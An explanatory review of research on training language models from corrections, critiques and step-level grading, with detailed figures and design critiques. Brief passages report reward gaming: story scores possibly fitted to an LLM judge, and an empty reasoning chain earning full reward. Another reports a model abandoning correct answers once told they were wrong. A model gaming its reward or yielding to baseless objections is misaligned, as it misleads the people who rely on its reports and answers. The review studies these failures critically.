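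The two sets differ in what a model can learn from a few hundred examples. Each StrategyQA question needs its own facts. Learning that Robin Williams died in 2014 doesn't help a model work out whether fingernails can carve quartz, and Geva and colleagues point out that training on StrategyQA alone cannot supply the outside knowledge it requires. In their tests, a fine-tuned model scored 63.6% without background text, and one that received the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs scored 70.7%. Half of the StrategyQA chains that the annotators examined lacked a necessary fact. Correcting a chain supplies the fact missing for that question but not the facts missing for other questions.

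Nearly all Sports Understanding questions follow one rule: identify the person's sport and the action's sport, then check whether they match. The examples that Joshi and colleagues published suggest that Llama 2 had trouble with the last step. Before fine-tuning, it said that Evgeni Malkin passing the puck was implausible because Malkin is an ice hockey player and ice hockey uses a puck. Those facts are correct but support the opposite conclusion. After fine-tuning, it gave the same reasons and answered "yes." A second example follows the same pattern. In the third, Llama 2 invented a left-footed baseball shot before fine-tuning, and afterward replied that baseball players don't take left-footed shots. Three selected examples can't show how common each error was, but a model that knows the relevant facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them could gain a lot from repeated practice with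 one rule.

A larger model had already learned this rule from far fewer examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put ten worked examples, all with correct reasoning, in a prompt for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. It scored 95.4% on Sports Understanding, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. PaLM was much bigger than any version of Llama 2, and the same researchers noticed that smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, much like the Malkin answer. Sports Understanding has since become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. It is part of BIG-Bench Hard, on which leading systems had passed 90% overall by early 2025, according to Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

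Flan-T5 did not improve on either set. AWS concluded that human feedback on reasoning errors can improve performance, but all six fine-tuned results in its table are lower than the corresponding results for prompting. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Multitask learning on StrategyQA and refinement on Sports Understanding seem to have made little difference, and the other combinations probably did some harm.

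On Sports Understanding, Flan-T5 trained on corrections of flawed answers it had written itself, while Llama 2 trained on corrections of Flan-T5's answers. Only Llama 2 improved. If the benefit came mainly from showing a model where its own reasoning goes wrong, Flan-T5 would have been more likely to improve. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in design and training, and the two versions of the study may not have used the same test questions. But the result fits the simpler explanation that Llama 2 benefited from seeing several hundred correct solutions.

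### Which part of the feedback helped

Joshi and colleagues tested this by removing one kind of feedback at a time, a procedure called ablation. All the runs used multitask learning with Llama 2.

| Feedback used in training | StrategyQA | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, error types and descriptions | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| Corrections and descriptions | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| Corrections and error types | 61.1% | 79.5% |

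Removing the error types did not change accuracy on StrategyQA and did not lower it on Sports Understanding. Accuracy on Sports Understanding rose four points when the researchers removed the descriptions, which must have taken the annotators the most care to write. That is eight questions out of 200, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the descriptions helped. The researchers concluded that the corrections were probably more valuable for answer accuracy.

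The ablation can't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Every run kept the corrections, so none shows how the model would do without them. Every run also kept either the types or the descriptions, and the two overlap heavily. A description of the Genie error, for example, more or less states its type. One could therefore have made up for the loss of the other, and a run with corrections alone would have shown whether it did.

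Even a run with corrections alone would not show whether starting from the model's errors helped. To test that, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune Llama 2 on correct reasoning chains for the same questions, written by people who had never seen a model's mistake. If this model had also reached about 75% on Sports Understanding, the gain would have come from ordinary training on good examples. If it had fallen clearly short, that would be evidence that correcting flawed chains produces better training material than writing new ones. AWS presents feedback on model-generated chains as an alternative to asking people to write chains from scratch, so a developer would also want this comparison before paying for annotation.

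Such a control was feasible in 2023 because StrategyQA already came with supporting Wikipedia paragraphs and a human-written breakdown of each question, which Geva and colleagues had collected for about $4 per complete example. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), a study of mathematical and commonsense questions, includes a baseline of this type, in which models train only on correct chains.

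In *What if you said that differently?* (2023), annotators also located, classified and described errors and suggested a repair, but they were not allowed to reveal the correct answer. Any improvement from this feedback therefore has to come from the account of the error. In the data from Joshi and colleagues, the correction states the right answer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the solution.

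### Recognising flawed reasoning chains

The paper's more striking result is that Llama 2 judged whether a chain of reasoning contained an error far more accurately after fine-tuning than with prompting. Joshi and colleagues set aside 173 further StrategyQA examples, used four of them as worked examples in a prompt, and had the model judge the rest. A judgement counted as correct if the model reported any error, even one of the wrong type, where the annotators had found one, or no error where they had found none. Total accuracy rose from 21.8% with prompting to 89.5% after multitask fine-tuning.

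Most of that rise reflects a change in the model's default verdict. The annotators had found errors in most of the chains, so always answering "error" would score 85.7%. The paper reports this baseline and notes in a footnote that the total favours the fine-tuned model because so many chains contain errors. It also gives separate accuracies for flawed chains and for sound ones, meaning those without a labelled error. Averaging the two gives balanced accuracy.

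| Judge | Accuracy on flawed chains | Accuracy on sound chains | Total accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Llama 2, prompting only | 9.7% | 92.0% | 21.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 100% | 29.3% | 89.5% | 64.7% |

On this measure, the score rose from about 51% to 65%. The percentages imply that 24 or 25 of the 169 chains were sound. Assuming 25, the prompted model accepted 23 of them, but also 130 of the 144 flawed chains. The fine-tuned model rejected every flawed chain, but it also rejected about 18 of the 25 sound ones, on average over three training runs. The share of chains in which the model reported an error rose from roughly 9% to 96%.

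The two versions of the model had received very different hints about how often to expect errors. Two of the four outputs in the untrained model's prompt were wrong, while 82.4% of the fine-tuning data was flawed, almost the same proportion as in the test. A model can do well on such a test by learning that errors are common, without getting any better at finding them.

If each judge keeps the accuracy shown in the table, the untrained judge will be right more often than the fine-tuned one whenever more than about 59% of the chains are sound. With a better system that produces sound chains 80% of the time, for example, the fine-tuned judge would be right about 43% of the time (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 29.3%) and the untrained one about 76%.

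Fine-tuning taught Llama 2 something about the difference between sound and unsound chains. It accepted about seven chains per run, and all of them were sound. Seven chains picked at random would all be sound only about one time in a million. The model may have learned to check the facts, or it may have learned to recognize some surface feature that sound chains tended to share. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 25 sound chains. Each one shifts the accuracy on sound chains by four points, and sampling error alone leaves balanced accuracy anywhere between about 56% and 74%. A few disputed labels could move it further.

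The model's tendency to find errors in almost every answer may also help explain the weak results of the other two methods on StrategyQA. In weighted voting, nearly all the sampled answers would get the same weight, so the result would be close to an unweighted vote. In refinement, the model may rewrite correct drafts because it labels them wrong. Neither explanation has direct support, because the researchers did not report how the model judged its answers in those experiments.

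AWS reported a smaller rise for Flan-T5, from 30.2% to 74.0%. It describes the test in the same way, with 173 additional StrategyQA examples, four of which went into the prompt. If these are the same examples, the fine-tuned model judged about 125 of 169 chains correctly, while always answering "error" would have been correct for about 144. The post doesn't give this baseline or separate results for flawed and sound chains, so the 74% is consistent with very different abilities to tell them apart. A model that judged about 107 of the 144 flawed chains and 18 of the 25 sound ones correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 73%, better than Llama 2's. A model that judged about 125 flawed chains and no sound ones correctly would have 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

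Both versions describe the result as better calibration, but neither measures calibration in the usual sense, because the model was never asked for a confidence level.

They don't measure users' trust either, although both give it as a reason for the work. No one outside the research team and its annotators saw the answers or the verdicts. Based on the counts above, a user who strictly followed the untrained judge's verdicts would accept 153 of the 169 chains, 130 of them flawed. A user who did the same with the fine-tuned judge would accept about seven sound chains and reject the other 18, along with all the flawed ones. The second user would trust fewer flawed chains but get almost nothing from the system.

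### Whose answers the model judged

Joshi and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model is better at judging "its own answer", but the data doesn't seem to fit that description. The judge was Llama 2, while the StrategyQA chains that the annotators labelled came from GPT-J, and the paper mentions no second round of annotation for chains written by Llama 2. Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2023) also name GPT-J as the source in the public data repository, *rich-feedback-reasoning*, where they describe the 173 extra examples as a test of whether models can judge "their generations". The blog version makes the same claim about Flan-T5, also with 173 labelled StrategyQA examples. If both versions used the same examples, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 can't both have written the chains, and probably neither did.

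Testing a model on another model's chains can make its self-judgement look better than it is, especially when the other model is older and weaker. Suppose GPT-J writes that Robin Williams is alive, but Llama 2 has learned that he died in 2014. Llama 2 can use that fact to catch the mistake. When a model checks its own answer, the false information that produced the error may also lead it to approve the answer. To test self-judgement properly, the annotators would have had to label chains that the fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote itself, including enough sound ones to measure how often it wrongly rejects them.

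## Training on corrections and written critiques

The study by Joshi and colleagues, which used human feedback, did not establish whether a model learns more from an explanation of an error than from a correct solution. Other researchers had a stronger model write the feedback, which made tens of thousands of examples affordable. Some of them also ran the comparisons that the Joshi study lacked.

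Training makes particular pieces of text more or less likely, so developers have to decide which text to make more likely when they use feedback. They can train the model to reproduce a correction, to write critiques, or to give, without a critique, an answer that it first reached with the help of one.

### Imitating corrections

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) used GPT-4 to write corrections. The researchers collected wrong solutions to training problems from several models. They gave GPT-4 each problem with a wrong solution and asked it to identify the incorrect step, explain the mistake and continue correctly from there. One worked example in GPT-4's prompt concerns James, who makes a film for $2,000 and sells 50,000 DVDs at a profit of $9 each. The wrong solution puts his profit at $450,000. The correction identifies step 4 as the error, explains that it leaves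 out the cost of making the film, and arrives at $448,000.

The researchers kept only corrections that ended in the right answer. They read 50 corrections and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. A poor correction identified the wrong step or gave an unreasonable explanation.

They then fine-tuned five models from the Llama family on a mixture of ordinary worked solutions and corrections. For each correction, the model received the problem and the wrong solution and learned to produce GPT-4's three-part reply. At test time, it only had to solve new problems. Accuracy rose for all five models on all five test sets, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. The largest Llama 2 model went from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

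Those comparisons are biased toward the corrections, which were added to the ordinary solutions and so gave the model more text to learn from. When both training sets had 5.8 million tokens, the largest Llama 2 model scored 83.5% on GSM8K with corrections and 82.1% without them. The 13-billion-weight version scored 65.7% with corrections and 64.2% without. Each gap is fewer than 20 of the 1,319 questions, so either could be chance on its own.

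Another comparison comes close to the control missing from the study by Joshi and colleagues. In it, researchers took the repaired solutions out of the corrections and added them to the training data as ordinary worked solutions. Both training sets contained the same repaired reasoning, but only one included the mistakes and explanations. Four of the five models did better when trained on that set. Mistakes and explanations seem to teach models something that correct solutions alone do not, although the effect is small and this comparison can't separate the value of the mistakes from the value of the explanations.

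### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models only to write critiques. The model receives a question and someone else's answer, and training adjusts it to

maximize p(critique | question, answer)

Joshi and colleagues used a similar objective as a side task alongside learning the corrections. Here, the model trains only on this objective but is tested on solving new problems. A likely reason this could help is that predicting a critique requires doing math. If the critique points out that a solution should have 56 where it has 54, a model has to do the multiplication to predict "56".

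The questions and answers came from WebInstruct, a collection that other models had extracted from educational websites and rewritten, and that had not been checked for correctness. GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques. Wang and colleagues compared training on these critiques with three kinds of imitation training, each also using 50,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three models of about 7 billion weights.

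| Training data | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers, unchecked | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged right | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| New answers written by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training to imitate unchecked answers made all three models worse than no training. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because GPT-4o supplied the knowledge in both. There, the models trained on critiques scored 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points higher. The averages are somewhat noisy, since one of the six tests has only 30 questions and counts as much as the others, but critique training did better for every model.

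Wang and colleagues also varied the ingredients, using Qwen2.5-Math:

- **A weaker critic.** With critiques by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 52.0% instead of 57.1%. That is still well above imitation of the checked answers (40.4%), but barely above imitation of GPT-4o's own answers (50.4%).
- **The model's own answers.** Critiques of solutions that Qwen2.5-Math had written itself gave 55.1%, slightly less than critiques of the WebInstruct answers.
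- **Shorter critiques.** Critiques are often longer than answers, so the model might just have benefited from more text. Short critiques still gave 55.2%.
- **Other collections.** WebInstruct was the worst of three sources for imitation (35.1%) and the best for critique training (57.1%). The other two reached about 53% with critiques.

The quality of the critic therefore matters more than the quality of the answers. GPT-4o, the critic, judged about 56% of the original answers right, but Wang and colleagues describe more than half of them as wrong, so it probably approved a fair number of errors. Training still worked despite these mistakes. All these scores count solved problems, so they don't show whether the models became better at judging their own answers. Training on verdicts alone targets that skill more directly.

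### Using critiques in training and doing without them later

Most users want a correct answer at the first attempt and won't write a critique to get it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for ways a model could learn from critiques during training and then answer without them. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using critiques written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Each critique was up to 200 words long and ended by stating whether the attempt was correct.

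One of their puzzles is to find the shortest route through a grid with obstacles. Early in training, the learner answered that no route existed because it wrongly ruled out moving down from the second square. The critique explained that the move was allowed and listed the squares that led to the destination. The learner's second attempt was correct: right, down, down, down. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner had kept answering "infeasible" whatever the grid.

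The obvious way to use such exchanges, rewarding the model for both attempts, improves the second attempt but on most tasks leaves the first about as good as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Rewarding a good second attempt makes it more likely given the question, the failed attempt and the critique, so the model learns how to answer when it has a critique. The model makes its first attempt from the question alone, and the reward for that attempt still depends only on whether it was right or wrong. The model could even earn its rewards while ignoring what the critique says.

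Song and colleagues' self-distillation method gives the second attempt a different role:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The larger model writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model reads the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a fresh solution that mentions neither the old answer nor the critique.
4. A checker scores the fresh solution.
5. Training makes a good solution more likely, and a bad one less likely, as a reply to the question alone.

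Distillation normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it is given the critique.

The size of each update depends on the advantage:

advantage of a revision = its reward − the average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, so their average reward is 0.25, and every revision is correct. Song and colleagues' version subtracts the first attempts' average from each revision's reward, which gives an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. The usual method subtracts the revisions' own average, which would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. With Song and colleagues' version, the model stops learning from correct revisions only when all the first attempts are correct too.

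Solutions that a model writes after seeing a critique are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard remedy weights each solution by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the critique. This ratio is a product over thousands of tokens, and on competition problems its logarithm averaged 142, so a few solutions would have dominated the training. Song and colleagues left the weights out. This biases the training somewhat, but in their tests it was more stable and more accurate than the weighted versions they tried.

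Their other method, feedback modelling, keeps the rewards for both attempts and adds the task of predicting the critique:

maximize (rewards for both attempts) + λ × log p(critique | question, attempt)

The number λ, 0.2 in these experiments, sets how much the prediction task counts. The task mainly helps by giving the model something to learn from even when it fails, since every attempt comes with a critique. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, the untrained model was right about once in 1,000 attempts. Song and colleagues show, for a simplified version of the training, that at this success rate, training on the reward alone would need on the order of 1,000 attempts to get one reliable indication of how to change the model.

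The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique available. The name in brackets is the set of problems used for training.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewards for both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
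| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, both methods more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding both attempts added nothing there, but on Binary Matrix it worked almost as well as the new methods. Both attempts use the same weights, so practice at revising can sometimes improve the first attempt. On the MATH500 competition problems, the gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were between 2 and 8 points. The puzzles come from a generator, so test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles and one good procedure solves them all. The same difference between tasks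 probably explains why results differed between Sports Understanding and StrategyQA in the human-feedback study.

Self-distillation also raised story-writing scores from 6.8 to 8.8 out of 10. A language model awarded those scores, so the increase may reflect writing suited to the judge rather than better stories, a risk seen in the work of Wen and colleagues.

The rewards on the puzzles depend on the final answer, and one of Song and colleagues' examples shows how this can encourage empty explanations. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the model must work out which of five islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Its first attempt assumed that Avery was truthful because of something Avery had said. The critique rightly called this circular and suggested testing assumptions one by one. The second attempt dropped the circular step but never worked out who was who. It discussed truth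 tables and elimination in general terms for several steps, said these methods would solve the puzzle, and then gave an answer. Checking that answer against the five statements confirms that it is right. The solution therefore earns the full reward, and self-distillation then makes an equally empty chain more likely as a first attempt. It is impossible to tell from the accuracy figures how often this happened.

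### Two related methods

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second attempt. The model answers, receives feedback, and then goes back over its original answer to compute how likely each token would have been if it had seen the feedback first:

signal for a token = log [p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) ÷ p(token | question, earlier tokens)]

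In their example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gives the token that extends the list to n a probability of 0.9 before seeing the feedback and 0.1 after. The token's signal is log(0.1 ÷ 0.9), about −2.2, so training makes that token less likely. For most other tokens, the signal is close to zero. An outcome reward would have penalized every token in the program equally. The method therefore locates the error, as step grading is meant to do, but without a separate grader.

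An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this method, using error messages and failed tests as feedback, scored 48.8% on recent programming problems, compared with 41.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, the method shows the model one of its own successful attempts at the same question. In this setting, average accuracy on science questions and tool use was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning, although ordinary reinforcement learning did better in biology. The models trained with the method also wrote much shorter answers, in some cases by a factor of 11.

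Shorter reasoning may make a model overconfident. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty as it reasons, and warns that this may make wrong answers more likely to come with unwarranted confidence. A teacher model that has already seen the feedback has less to be uncertain about, and the student model may copy its confidence without having the same information.

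In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use critiques only when all of the model's sampled answers to a question are wrong, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning with no signal to learn from. Their method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise those answers with the help of critiques, then adds a few revisions to the original answers in the training group, choosing correct ones first. With seven wrong answers and one correct revision, the average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero. The method also gives extra weight to tokens that the model found unlikely, since these are where the revision differs from what the model usually writes. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on eight tests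 was about 4.5 points higher than without critiques.

### Whether the content of the critique matters

A critique states that an answer is wrong and explains why. When Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with a single sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on hard questions. They took a Qwen2.5 model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and selected the training questions it had failed in all four tries, about 29% of the total. When they told the model only that its solution was incorrect, it repaired a solution for 7% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer left the figure at 7%, while a step-by-step critique raised it to 55%.

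They also give a mathematical reason to expect a large effect. Suppose a solution has five steps and each step has ten options. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the model may have to search through 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the model can settle the steps one at a time in at most 10 × 5 = 50 tries. The argument assumes that the critic always locates the error correctly.

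A detailed critique can also give away the solution. The critique in the grid puzzle listed every square on the route. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, the learner reasoned correctly about a sum of cubes but made a mistake adding the last two numbers, and the critique gave the correct total, which was the answer. Part of the gap between 7% and 55% may therefore come from critiques solving steps for the learner rather than from diagnosing the error.

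Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*. They put eight worked examples in a prompt, in one of three forms: correct solutions only, wrong solutions next to correct ones, or the same pairs with an explanation of each mistake. They tested seven models on four sets of mathematics problems. The models had to solve new problems, repair wrong solutions, or judge whether a solution was right.

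Showing mistakes without explanations worked better than showing them with explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, problem set and task, and better than showing only correct solutions in 85%. For solving new problems, the average advantage was 1.9 points over prompts with explanations and 1.6 points over correct solutions alone. The mistakes usually helped more than six additional correct examples, so longer prompts alone don't explain the benefit. The models could also work out explanations themselves. On a scale from 0 to 2, experts gave an average of 0.98 to explanations from models that had seen no example explanations, and 1.01 to those from models that had.

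This experiment involved no training, and Alazraki and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so it doesn't directly contradict the other results. The prompts always paired a wrong solution with a correct one, which let the model compare them, and the explanations were about different problems from the one the model had to solve. During training with critiques, by contrast, the model usually has no correct solution to look at, and the critique is about the attempt it has to repair.

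An explanation therefore seems to add little when the model already has a correct solution to compare, and much more when the explanation is its main source of information. This would also explain the ablation by Joshi and colleagues, in which Llama 2 did no worse when they removed the error descriptions and kept the corrections. Critique Fine-Tuning fits less well, because its models learned more from critiques than from GPT-4o's complete solutions, possibly because writing critiques is useful practice in itself.

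### Errors in the model's own text

In all these methods, a prompt asks the model to examine a faulty answer. In ordinary use, the model would have to notice an error in a reply it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this difference matters by planting the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one simple example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was at the start of its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

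Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (recovery rate for errors in its own text ÷ recovery rate for the same errors in the user's text)

where recovery means reaching the right final answer in spite of the error. A value of 0 means that the model treats both alike, and 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own text. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Since the models could fix the same errors elsewhere, they did not lack the knowledge to do so.

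The probable cause is the models' training data. In widely used fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and approve polished answers. Collections of text from reasoning models contain dozens of such words per example. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any further training.

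Tsui then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 reasoning chains that included self-corrections, which reduced its average blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the chains were about mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical tests, so it had learned a general habit of correcting itself.

| Test set | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Recovery from errors in own text, after |
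|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 83% | 9% | 62% |
| School word problems | 97% | 35% | 36% |
| Competition mathematics | 89% | 21% | 23% |

On competition mathematics, the fine-tuned model treated its own errors nearly the same way as the user's, but it failed to recover from most errors of either kind (last column).

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed some of the others because of false information, as in the Genie example. Training on self-correction can bring out an ability the model already has, but it can't supply a missing fact. The blind spot was small or even negative in models with reasoning training, so this fault matters less for them.

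### Obeying criticism instead of weighing it

Being ready to revise helps a model only if it can tell good criticism from bad. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues examined this in a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three stages. It first imitated reasoning chains written by a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then trained on its own correct answers. The last stage, preference optimization, used pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, and raised the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. Accuracy on the test reactions rose from 1.2% before training to 31.0% after the first stage, 38.9% after the second and 42.8% after the third.

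The researchers then replied to each prediction with a short message, whether or not the prediction was right. One message said the answer was wrong, and another neutrally asked the model to review it. For comparison, they had the model answer the same question again from scratch. The table shows the results separately for predictions that were initially right and initially wrong.

| After this stage | Right answers lost: neutral review | Right answers lost: told "wrong" | Right answers lost: fresh attempt | Wrong answers fixed: told "wrong" | Wrong answers fixed: fresh attempt |
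|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Kimi K3 | 5.7% | 31.0% | 41.8% | 6.3% | 17.2% |
| Own correct answers | 3.2% | 21.5% | 28.0% | 6.0% | 17.7% |
| Preference optimization | 3.6% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 6.4% | 17.4% |

When the model was told it was wrong, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that it treated the criticism as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence. After the last stage, even a mild hint that there might be a problem made it abandon about 12% of its correct answers.

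Preference optimization made the problem worse. Compared with a neutral review, telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first training stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. The model lost almost as large a share of its right answers after the first stage as after the third, but its early answers were unstable, and a fresh attempt would have lost even more of them. Criticism made the model lose more right answers than a fresh attempt only after the third stage, when its answers had become steadier. The final model was the most accurate of the three, but a user who wrongly objected to a correct prediction had about a one-in-three chance of getting the model to abandon it.

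Aneesh and colleagues tested the effect of criticism on only one small model, ran each training stage once, and never trained the model to use feedback. The message "wrong" was designed to carry no information, whereas a real user who objects often has a reason. But a model that treated the objection as a cue to check its work should have corrected more of its wrong answers than this one did. The training data offered few examples of such checking, as only 11% of Kimi K3's reasoning chains contained a phrase signalling a second thought. After imitating those chains, the model reconsidered about as rarely, although it had done so in every chain before training.

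Methods that train on feedback may not teach a model to reject mistaken criticism, because of the cases they select. The corrections in *Learning From Mistakes* all start from wrong solutions. Song and colleagues generally ended the exchange once an attempt was right, and in Critique-GRPO the model revises only when all its first answers are wrong. A model trained in these ways practises changing its answer after criticism, but gets little or no practice in keeping a right answer when the criticism is mistaken. Aneesh and colleagues propose training on failed attempts together with a diagnosis and a recovery. To teach a model to weigh criticism, a developer would probably also have to include correct answers paired with false objections, and reward the model for keeping those answers.

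## Grading the reasoning steps as well as the answer

Step grading, also called process supervision, replaces the written critique with a score for each reasoning step, which reinforcement learning can use directly. It is meant to correct a weakness of outcome rewards, which give the same credit to a sound derivation and a flawed one that reaches the right answer by luck.

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 15 pencils and finds that 20 pencils are broken. How many are usable? One solution has 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 20 = 160. A second has 12 × 15 = 170 and 170 − 20 = 160. Both steps in the second solution are wrong, but the first error makes the result 10 too low and the second adds 10, so the final answer is right. An outcome reward gives both solutions 1, so training reinforces the false multiplication as strongly as the true one. The model may then repeat the false multiplication in a problem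 where no other error cancels it.

### How a step grader works

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of grader by what they predict:

outcome grader: p(the final answer is correct | question, whole solution)

step grader: p(this step is correct | question, earlier steps, this step)

Outcome graders and step graders are usually fine-tuned language models. Developers can easily label data for an outcome grader by sampling solutions and comparing the final answers with an answer key. Labels for single steps are harder to get. People can read each solution and mark the first wrong step, or a model can continue the solution several times from each step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.75. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, needs no human readers, but it measures how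 often the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is justified.

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying them estimates the probability that every step is correct. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.77, and if one of them drops to 0.20, the product falls to 0.16. Averaging penalizes a single bad step less, and the same drop lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80. Developers can use the combined score to pick the best of several finished solutions, to reward the model during reinforcement learning, or to decide which solutions the model trains on.

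### Early results with human step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K's school word problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They measured how often the model's answers were wrong and how many of its right answers came with at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people read the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each version of the model.

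To train the step grader, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

In the table, "imitation" means fine-tuning on worked solutions written by people. In every case the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a majority vote or a grader chose among them.

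| Training | Choice among solutions | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome grader | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | Outcome grader | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Step grader | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome grader | Outcome grader | 3.4% | 12.7% |
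| Imitation, then rewards from a step grader | Step grader | 3.8% | 12.9% |

When answers were chosen by majority vote, the model that trained only on right answers got about as many problems wrong as the one that imitated human solutions, but far more of its right answers had flawed reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man needs for two days if he goes out three times a day and uses two masks each time. The model correctly found that he needs six masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, the right answer.

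The 3.4% was a large improvement on the best earlier model with a known figure, which had flawed reasoning behind 14.0% of its right answers. Surprisingly, that result came from an outcome grader. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer in advance. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

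The small differences in the last four rows mean little, because the people reading the solutions often disagreed. Counting only errors that both readers marked would lower the 19.8% average in the top row to 7.9%, and counting every error that either reader marked would raise it to 31.7%. The graders' scores also helped decide when not to answer. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest step-grader scores cut the error rate among the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%.

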